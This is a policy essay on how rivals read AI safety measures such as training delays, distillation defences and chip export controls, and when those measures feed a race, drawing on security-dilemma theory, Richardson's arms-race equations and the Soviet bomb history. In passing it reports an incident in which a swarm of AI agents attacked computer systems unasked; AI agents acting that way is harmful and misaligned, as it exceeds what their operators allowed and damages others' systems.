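# How rivals read AI safety measures, and when precautions speed up a race

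## What counts as a defensive measure, and how a rival sees it

A defensive safety measure is any step that a company or government developing artificial intelligence (AI) takes with the stated purpose of preventing harm from AI or protecting AI systems, even if it has other effects. This definition uses the stated purpose because competitors often dispute the real one. For example, a company may hold back a model that it considers dangerous, publish tests of what the model could help an attacker do, or tighten the security around its computers. A government may restrict who can buy the most advanced chips.

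Whether or not a precaution works, it can make a race more dangerous if a rival takes it as proof of a powerful new ability, or of hostile intent, and speeds up. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" when steps that make one party safer make another less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is prone to this problem. Some people believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the rest. A government that shares this belief has reason to fear a rival's progress, and it cannot count AI capability the way it counts planes or missiles.

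A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers red-team a model by trying to make it do harm or fail, and they report its abilities, tests and safeguards in a system card. The public reads the system card to learn about the risks, and competitors can use it to learn what the model can do.

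### The loop

The worry about precautions comes down to a sequence of five steps:

1. One party takes a defensive measure.
2. A rival observes it.
3. The rival infers something about the first party's abilities or intentions.
4. The rival responds, for instance by putting more money and people into faster development.
5. The first party reacts to that response, perhaps with a further precaution, and the sequence starts again.

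Some safety measures are hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The public learned of the delay on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed it in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Had he kept quiet, rivals would have had little to interpret. A government can't keep export restrictions quiet in this way, because exporters must know the rules to obey them.

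A rival that does observe a measure may understand it correctly or ignore it. It may want to speed up but lack the chips. It may already be going as fast as it can, which makes the loop hard to prove, because a company that would have hired the same people and bought the same chips anyway has not responded to the measure. Finally, the first party may fail to notice the response or decide it poses no threat.

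A rival can also respond to a precaution by copying it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top" and says that competitors became much more interested in a safety practice after a few job candidates told them they had chosen Anthropic because of it. When rivals respond this way, each precaution prompts another and nobody speeds up development.

Safety work can also increase danger without anyone misreading it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that compares AI with nuclear technology, describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger in that model comes from the developer's own confidence, whereas in the five-step loop it comes from what someone else believes.

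### The parties in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and they are close in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the group's capability index, with Google nearer the front than at any time since February. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the same newsletter.

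The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, DeepSeek, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They favour open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service in late October and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The top American models are closed, and customers can reach them only through interfaces the developer controls. An American laboratory can therefore inspect Kimi's weights on its own machines, while a Chinese one can at most send questions to Claude and has only documents and rumours about models Anthropic has not released.

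The United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national power, but in different ways. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The United States restricts chip exports to China and has also taken steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Bogaart and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

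How far behind the Chinese models are depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a public index. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026.

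In cybersecurity the gap looks larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

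All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that China may well have very good systems it has not shown, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Each side therefore has to guess when forming its threat perception, its estimate of what the other can do and means to do to it. Openly releasing a model does not remove the fear either. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, analysts warned that the Chinese company could narrow the American lead within weeks.

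### Restraint, protection and denial

Defensive measures fall into three kinds, according to whose conduct or property they touch.

Restraint means limiting one's own conduct. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a current example, and it is sizeable by industry standards. It is a little under half the 93-day gap that Raschka measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier.

Protection means guarding one's own assets. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These defences stop outsiders from using a company's product to build a competitor.

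Denial means limiting what a rival can obtain. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy one of Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). A US Commerce Department rule that came into force that day requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Among other restrictions, the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three more countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

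The difference matters because only denial takes resources away from a rival. When an American company withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, a Chinese laboratory still has the same chips, staff and data, so whether it speeds up depends entirely on what it infers from the decision. A company that loses access to rented processors has to find others, whatever it thinks of American motives. Denial can therefore provoke a response almost without the third step of the loop, because it gives the rival a practical reason to act even before any suspicion adds to it.

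Withholding a model does put others at some disadvantage, however. One security researcher told Axios that he studies frontier models to see how abilities such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing, and he feared that limits on access would leave defenders less able to anticipate what comes next. A foreign government has the same problem, because its experts cannot test a withheld model and have to guess what it can do.

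Many measures belong to two kinds at once. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives two main purposes for the training delay. One is to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the other is to improve the security of its weights. The delay is restraint, and the company is using the time partly for protection.

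Distillation defences protect the company that builds them, but they can look like an attempt to hold rivals back, even when they have little effect on those rivals in practice. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), describes people who believe that open models advanced only by distillation and that the new defences pull away the ladder they were climbing. He disagrees, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released after the defences went up. Raschka's figures give his view some support: Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights appeared, and K3.1 Pro was 64. However, two releases from one company cannot show how the defences affected Chinese laboratories in general.

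In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which nations would surrender nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. Americans could present this as restraint, since they alone had the bomb. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Further causes given in other work she reviews include worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

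### Four inferences

A rival that observes a precaution can draw at least four conclusions from it, and they point to different responses.

A rival can take a precaution as a sign that the other side has something powerful, because precautions usually come with a reason, and the reason can contain a claim about capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. A competitor who believes him learns that the leading American laboratories are accelerating, and so has a motive to hurry.

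The inference *they mean us harm* concerns intentions. It is central to the spiral model, in which hostility grows because parties that mainly want security misread each other's precautions as aggression. Here the rival may have more to go on than the measure itself. In the November essay announcing the delay, Amodei also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan combines talks with China on AI safety with continued export controls. An official in Beijing who reads the whole essay will find both an act of restraint and a defence of denying China technology, and may reasonably wonder which is the policy.

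A rival may see safety measures as advertising. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to shut out competitors. She Zongming writes that the American companies made a show of calling for a slowdown, then took turns releasing flagship models all autumn. Similar doubts appear outside China. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the training delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the next stage of work as usual. A rival that thinks this way will not panic, which stops the loop, but it will also see no reason to slow down in return, even when the restraint is sincere.

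*They are afraid, or behind.* After Kimi K3 in July, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models until late October. She Zongming reports that many observers concluded the gap had reopened, and that some saw the timing, just after the Americans had strengthened their distillation defences, as an admission of copying. From outside, a laboratory holding back a flagship for more safety tests looks much like one with no flagship to release. A rival might also read a slowdown as fear. Amodei's second reason for slowing down was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. A rival might conclude that the Americans do not trust their own AI systems, and then either check its own more carefully or see a chance to catch up.

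The same measure can support several of these readings at once. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought the six-week delay was sincere and a real sacrifice. The commenter also suspected that Anthropic could accept the delay because Chinese competitors, cut off from distillation, had begun to fall behind, which would make its caution a sign of a comfortable lead.

Advocates of restraint want a rival to conclude instead that the danger is real and that the other side will hold back if its competitors do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. A shorter delay by a single company requires the rival to take more on trust. To address this, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees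 have so they can confirm what the company is doing, though a laboratory in Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the evaluators.

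## The security dilemma and the spiral model

Two scholars described the fear behind this loop in the early years of the Cold War. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). No world government protects states from one another, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the arms are for, so they arm too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. The British historian Herbert Butterfield gave a more psychological account in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He argued that people feel their own fear of an enemy but struggle to imagine the enemy's fear of them. They know they mean no harm, and they forget that the enemy cannot know this.

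The American political scientist Robert Jervis built on both. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis 1976) contrasted the spiral model with its main competitor, the deterrence model. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) then examined when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters. Householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few measures like that. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked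 that they could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Even parties that want the same thing can fail to get it. In a story from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts his companions will go after the rabbit before they do. The worse it would be to be left waiting, the less doubt it takes to make him leave. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first. Like those supporters, people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world will not want to wait and see.

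### Two conditions and four worlds

Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on two conditions. One is the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending. When defence is easier, a threatened state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its rival did. The rival then needs to add even fewer, and the race dies down. When attack is easier, small additions don't restore safety, and in a crisis both sides have a reason to strike first.

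Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter more than the truth. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced most European leaders that attackers would win, so before 1914 they armed heavily and planned to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

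The other condition is whether observers can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis is less pessimistic, because a fort or a system that warns of an attack cannot occupy another country. But even forts and air defences can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realised that France could not invade. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

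Together the two conditions produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive steps look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be fairly safe. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

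AI probably belongs in the top row, because the same chips and staff can serve a safety test or a push for the lead, and outsiders cannot see what a laboratory does after it announces a pause. The column is harder to choose. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would let its holder overpower everyone else, or whether others could protect themselves with slightly older systems. But as in 1914, leaders may act as if attack were easier simply because they believe it is.

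### Missile defence

Between nuclear powers, missile defence can be among the most threatening things a government builds, even though an interceptor is used only after someone else fires a missile. Under nuclear deterrence, Jervis wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to expect to lose its own cities if it attacked the other. A country that could protect its cities would lose that fear, and could attack or make threats more freely.

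Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's, and one country builds interceptors that can stop 100. If the country without interceptors attacks first with all its missiles, 900 get through. If the country with interceptors attacks first, its rival has only 100 missiles left, and the interceptors can stop them all. The interceptors therefore protect their owner far better if it strikes first. A rival that works this out will worry about them even if it believes their builders only want to save lives.

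In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. Some arms-control experts opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would protect a country's ability to retaliate without protecting its population. Jervis thought that a Soviet attempt to regain a defence against nuclear attack would create a severe security dilemma even if the Soviets had no aggressive aims.

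The example suggests that AI precautions can be judged by what they would let their owner do next. A laboratory that delays training a model takes away nothing its rival relies on for safety, but a government that used AI to make itself immune to retaliation would take away its rival's means of deterring an attack, even if its reasons were defensive.

### How good intentions mislead

Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. Leaders may not see that their own arms frighten others, and they may not see that others arm out of fear. Such leaders know that their own arms are only for defence, and they assume that the other side knows it too. If the other side objects or arms in reply, they conclude that it must have been planning aggression, because they think it has no legitimate reason to do either.

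In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way before a Senate committee considering the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance. He said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical saying that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this view, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of aggressive intent.

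American opinion later became less certain. Jervis cites a survey in which 36% of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

Overlooking an option can have the same effect as misjudging a rival's motives. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the case in which neither did. It favoured building.

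Restraint is especially easy to miss. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with military manoeuvres. American leaders said afterwards that each side had read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. If AI follows the same pattern, Chinese officials will give a new chip rule more weight than a postponed training run.

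### The deterrence model

The deterrence model instead assumes a rival that wants to gain at others' expense and will do so unless they resist. In this model, tolerating such a rival leads to conflict, firmness prevents conflict, and concessions encourage further demands.

The two models recommend opposite policies whenever a rival arms or protests. If the rival is afraid, new weapons will frighten it further, so the right response is reassurance, which means acting in ways meant to convince it that one does not intend to exploit it. If the rival is greedy, reassurance will encourage it. Britain made the mistake of reassuring a greedy rival in the 1930s. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but it "helped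 destroy Europe".

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) divides states into greedy and insecure ones. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's own military position and showing resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the same steps may make it more dangerous. The two kinds look alike from outside, since both build weapons and object to other states' weapons.

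The spiral and deterrence models mostly stop conflicting in the bottom row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can be told apart. A state that can buy forts that are useless for attack can hold off a greedy neighbour without alarming a frightened one. Policymakers who believe either model therefore have good reason to look for AI precautions whose defensive purpose a rival can check.

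People seem to lean towards firmness when they have to decide quickly. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, argue that the deterrence model is intuitive and that careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They found support in an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts by American Cold War officials, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Firmness isn't necessarily wrong, and they suspect that retaliating by instinct served our ancestors well. But their findings imply that officials who have little time to interpret a rival's AI measure are more likely to get tough than to ask whether the rival is afraid.

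### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and a Quaker, turned the arms race into mathematics. Let x and y be the effort that two rivals put into arms. Their efforts change over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first party's effort grows. It rises with the rival's effort y, and k measures how strongly the first party reacts. It falls as the party's own effort x grows, because arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The coefficient a measures this weariness. The constant g covers grievances and ambitions that would make the party arm even against an unarmed rival. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the rival.

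The race comes to rest when neither effort is changing. Setting both equations to zero and solving them gives the resting point:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The two efforts settle there if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the two parties' weariness outweighs their reactions to each other. Otherwise both efforts grow without limit.

Now set a, b, g and h to 1 and let both sides react equally strongly, so that k = l. The resting point becomes 1/(1 − k) for each side. With reactions of 0.5 the rivals settle at an effort of 2 each, and with reactions of 0.9 they settle at 10. With reactions of 1.1 they never settle. If both start from zero, each side's effort grows as follows:

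| Time | Reaction 0.5 | Reaction 0.9 | Reaction 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | no limit |

The last two columns are almost the same at time 1, although one race will level off and the other will grow without limit. Someone with imperfect figures could not tell from the first stage of a real race which kind it was. For the same reason, the growth of both the American and the Chinese AI efforts in 2025 and 2026 does not show whether their spending will level off.

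One calm party can make a large difference, because stability depends on k multiplied by l. Suppose the first party is very nervous (k = 2) and the second reacts mildly (l = 0.4). The race still settles, with effort at 15 for the nervous party and 7 for the calm one. If the calm party halves its reaction to l = 0.2, the nervous party's effort falls to 5 and its own falls to 2. The nervous party's effort falls because it has less to react to, even though k is still 2.

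The equations fit Jervis's argument well. An advantage for defence lowers k and l, because each side can answer a threat with a smaller step. He also notes that Richardson's theory suits the years before the First World War, when states adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another.

However, the equations leave out most of what matters about precautions. They assume that neither party plans ahead, bargains or has a limited budget, and they don't distinguish defensive arms, such as forts, from offensive ones, such as tanks. Because k can have the same value whether a party reacts from fear or from greed, the equations cannot be used to choose between the spiral and deterrence models. They also assume that each party sees the other's true effort. An AI developer that withholds a model has not increased x, so under Richardson's equations its rival would not react. Describing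 the loop would require replacing x in the second equation with the rival's estimate of x, which can jump when the first party announces that it has something too dangerous to release.

### What survey experiments found

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran paired survey experiments in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most here. They tested how prone each public is to security dilemma thinking, and whether taking the other country's point of view makes people less so. They found evidence of the dilemma at the level of individuals, and it was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

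Empathy, in the sense of trying to work out what the other side thinks, significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them towards escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what they already believed. Someone who thinks the other country is frightened may want to calm it down, while someone who thinks it is hostile may come away more alarmed, with a more vivid idea of its plans.

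*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from both countries, partly contradicts that finding. It reports that perspective-taking reduced people's preference for escalation, but that little of the reduction came from a change in how they saw the security dilemma. Nationalism consistently predicted more hawkish views. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that asking people to imagine the other side's position will reliably calm a dispute.

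Bell and Quek's *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025) tested four other possible remedies in parallel experiments in early 2020 and mid-2023. The researchers prompted American and Chinese respondents to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the economic ties between the countries, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the dilemma works in both directions. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. This is some evidence against the hope that explaining a spiral can end it. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's two conditions, because reminding people that defensive weapons exist is a much smaller change than a rival switching to them.

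Ordinary citizens do not set AI policy. However, Kertzer separately analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much elites and the public differ. In three further experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, so deciding by committee offers little protection against them. The surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to how officials might react, but they concern military rivalry in general, and a postponed AI model is much less familiar than a warship.

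### Objections

The most basic objection to the spiral model is that some states really are greedy, and rivals who fear them have not misread them. Jervis himself came to doubt that the model explained its most famous example, the Cold War. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis had argued the security dilemma did not cause it, and Jervis admits in *Psychology and Security* that he has given different answers over the years. If the theory's best-known author could not settle the question after the Soviet archives had begun to open, a confident diagnosis of the AI race in 2026 deserves suspicion.

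In APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Van Jackson similarly questions whether China and the United States have defensive intentions today, and points to nationalism on both sides. But he still thinks feedback loops can do harm. A conflict that begins with ambition can get worse because each side frightens the other.

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) argues that the dilemma gives the spiral model a "rational foundation", because states that want only security can have good reasons to compete. This answers the objection that the spiral depends on mistakes that well-informed leaders should be able to avoid. As the NonZero Newsletter explains, a government may correctly believe that its neighbour is peaceful today and still not know what the neighbour will want later. A new leader can inherit the old leader's weapons. Chinese officials could fully believe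 an American company's safety policy and still plan for a change of managers or for the US government to take control of the company's models.

Some theorists reply that rational, peaceful states should be able to prove their intentions. Yoder and Haynes, in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, describe the claim that there is always some cooperative step that takes enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too risky to take. If so, spirals between rational states should be rare. For AI, this depends on whether such steps exist. A company may see delaying for a few months as a great risk, while everyone else sees it as a small sacrifice.

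The Chinese scholar Tang Shiping objects to loose use of the term "security dilemma". In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), he reserves it for cases with no authority above the parties, no malign intentions on either side, and a build-up of power that includes some ability to attack. Chip controls fit this definition badly because their purpose is to limit what China can obtain, so any harm to its AI industry is hardly accidental. Delaying a model also fits badly, because delay gives its developer no new means of attack.

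Although a race is dangerous whatever scholars call it, Tang's narrower definition is useful for choosing a remedy, because the remedy depends on whether the threat is intended. A government can clear up an unintended threat by explaining or redesigning the measure, but explaining an intended threat will only confirm it.

### The dilemma applied to AI

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes the recent history of AI as a security dilemma. The success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind. They also worried that a foreign chatbot could spread ideas that threaten the Communist Party's rule, a concern that American accounts of the race often leave out. China responded by regulating generative AI while advancing its own technology. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States and began a more intense phase of competition.

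In Zeng's history, each side's gains frighten the other, but the first step was OpenAI's launch of a commercial product, which was not meant to improve anyone's safety. China's regulation was the defensive step, whereas DeepSeek's technical success was what alarmed Americans. The history is therefore good evidence that AI capabilities provoke rivals, though much weaker evidence about whether precautions do.

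In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's elements of the security dilemma to AI one by one. There is no binding global treaty on AI and no authority to enforce one. Each country suspects the other. Americans saw a challenge in China's investment in high technology, and the Chinese see American export controls and investment screening as attempts to contain them. Both countries compete in the name of security, but neither feels safer.

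The security dilemma fits the suspicion between AI rivals well, but it fits the outcome, a decline in security, less well. As evidence of that decline, Xiao cites surveys in which people in many countries say they feel insecure, but wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could explain those answers without AI. Xiao's main example of a defensive measure is also denial, which can provoke a response even if the rival reads it correctly.

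*Beyond the AI Race*, a separate essay by Xiao, blames the language of a "race", which treats every gain for one country as a loss for the other and so leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as strategic moves. Xiao adds a danger specific to AI: a system's failure may look like a deliberate attack and happen too fast for anyone to investigate before responding. Both essays propose modest remedies that do not require either side to believe the other is harmless. These include technical exchanges on safety testing, agreed terms for describing risks, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xiao also wants each country to say clearly which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, and then stop enlarging them.

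### Four tests for a real spiral

Two parties that speed up at the same time may be frightening each other, or they may both want the same prize. To call an episode a spiral set off by a precaution, one needs evidence of four things:

1. **The rival noticed the measure.** Officials or developers on the other side should have discussed it, or at least have had a chance to learn of it, before they responded.
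2. **The rival drew a threatening inference.** It took the measure as a sign of dangerous capability or hostile intent. Public outrage is only moderate evidence, because governments also complain for effect.
3. **The rival did something it would not otherwise have done.** This is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is a plan that changed after the measure.
4. **The first party reacted in turn.** It took a further step because of the rival's response. Without this the measure has provoked someone, but there is no loop.

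Zeng's case shows how demanding these tests are. Chinese leaders clearly noticed ChatGPT and found it threatening, and DeepSeek later alarmed the United States. But China had been investing heavily in high technology for years before ChatGPT, so some of what followed would have happened anyway. Even if the case fully passed the last two tests, it would show a spiral that began with a product launch rather than a safety measure.

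## How a precaution becomes evidence about capability

A rival that cannot see inside a laboratory has to estimate the laboratory's capabilities from what is visible outside, which often includes its precautions. How much a precaution should change that estimate depends on whether the laboratory might have taken it even if it had nothing dangerous to guard.

### Signals and indices

Jervis studied this kind of inference before he turned to the security dilemma. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) he divided the evidence one government has about another into signals and indices. An actor sends a signal to create an impression, and can often do so with little effort whether or not the signal is true. An index is evidence that the actor cannot easily manipulate, because faking it would take too much effort or because it reflects something basic about the actor. A man who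 says he is calm is sending a signal, and his shaking hands are an index. *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work on credible threats and to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a kind of performance.

Most AI precautions mix signals and indices. A company's announcement that it is holding back a dangerous model is a signal, and any company could make it. The sales it gives up are closer to an index, because few companies can afford to do that for long. A system card is also a signal, since the developer picks the tests and writes the text, but if outsiders rerun the tests on the model, their results are an index. Silence can also be an index when a laboratory's researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject, because they probably do not mean it as a message.

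An index can lose its value once people know that others rely on it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this among the problems AI companies face in showing good intentions, along with how easily others can fake a signal and how its meaning changes with context. If everyone treats a withheld model as proof of power, a company that wants to look powerful has a reason to withhold one.

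### Flerov and the empty journals

The best-known case of someone reading a precaution as proof of a capability comes from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. American physicists published no response. Ptak, a bookseller who specialises in the history of science, relays a later history's claim that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were hiding something.

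Soviet work on nuclear fission stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Flerov went into the air force but kept looking for foreign research on uranium. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes how he found that recent American, British and German physics journals did not mention fission, although articles on it had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret because foreign governments were trying to build a bomb.

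Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist he had worked under, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science on the State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort. In April 1942, with no reply from either, he wrote to Stalin. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, he proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

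Flerov was right about Britain and the United States. But papers on fission had disappeared from German journals too, and Germany essentially decided not to build a bomb. Its project employed perhaps 1,000 people in all. The missing papers were good evidence of secrecy, but not of how large or advanced the secret work was.

Other Soviet scientists could read the same journals as Flerov but did not reach his conclusion. Zhang (2023), in *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (roughly, "The role of intelligence in creating the first Soviet nuclear weapons"), describes how military intelligence began asking the Academy of Sciences in May 1942 whether foreign work on a uranium bomb was realistic. The Academy replied that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad and thought a bomb unlikely during the war. Flerov treated the lack of news as evidence. Jervis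 proposed as a general rule that the more ambiguous the evidence, the more an observer's existing theory determines what he makes of it. This fits the difference between Flerov and the Academy, since Flerov already believed that a bomb could work.

### What the letter changed

Soviet spies got better information than the journals offered, and got it sooner. According to Zhang, Moscow ordered them in the autumn of 1940 to collect information on British and American nuclear weapons research. Between July and early October 1941, agents reported on the meetings of Britain's uranium committee, including its estimates of how powerful a bomb would be and how much uranium it would need. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that the committee's MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched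 uranium, reached Moscow in October 1941. That was six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin.

The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, was suspicious of information that seemed too good. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that he suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Zhang says instead that Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally.

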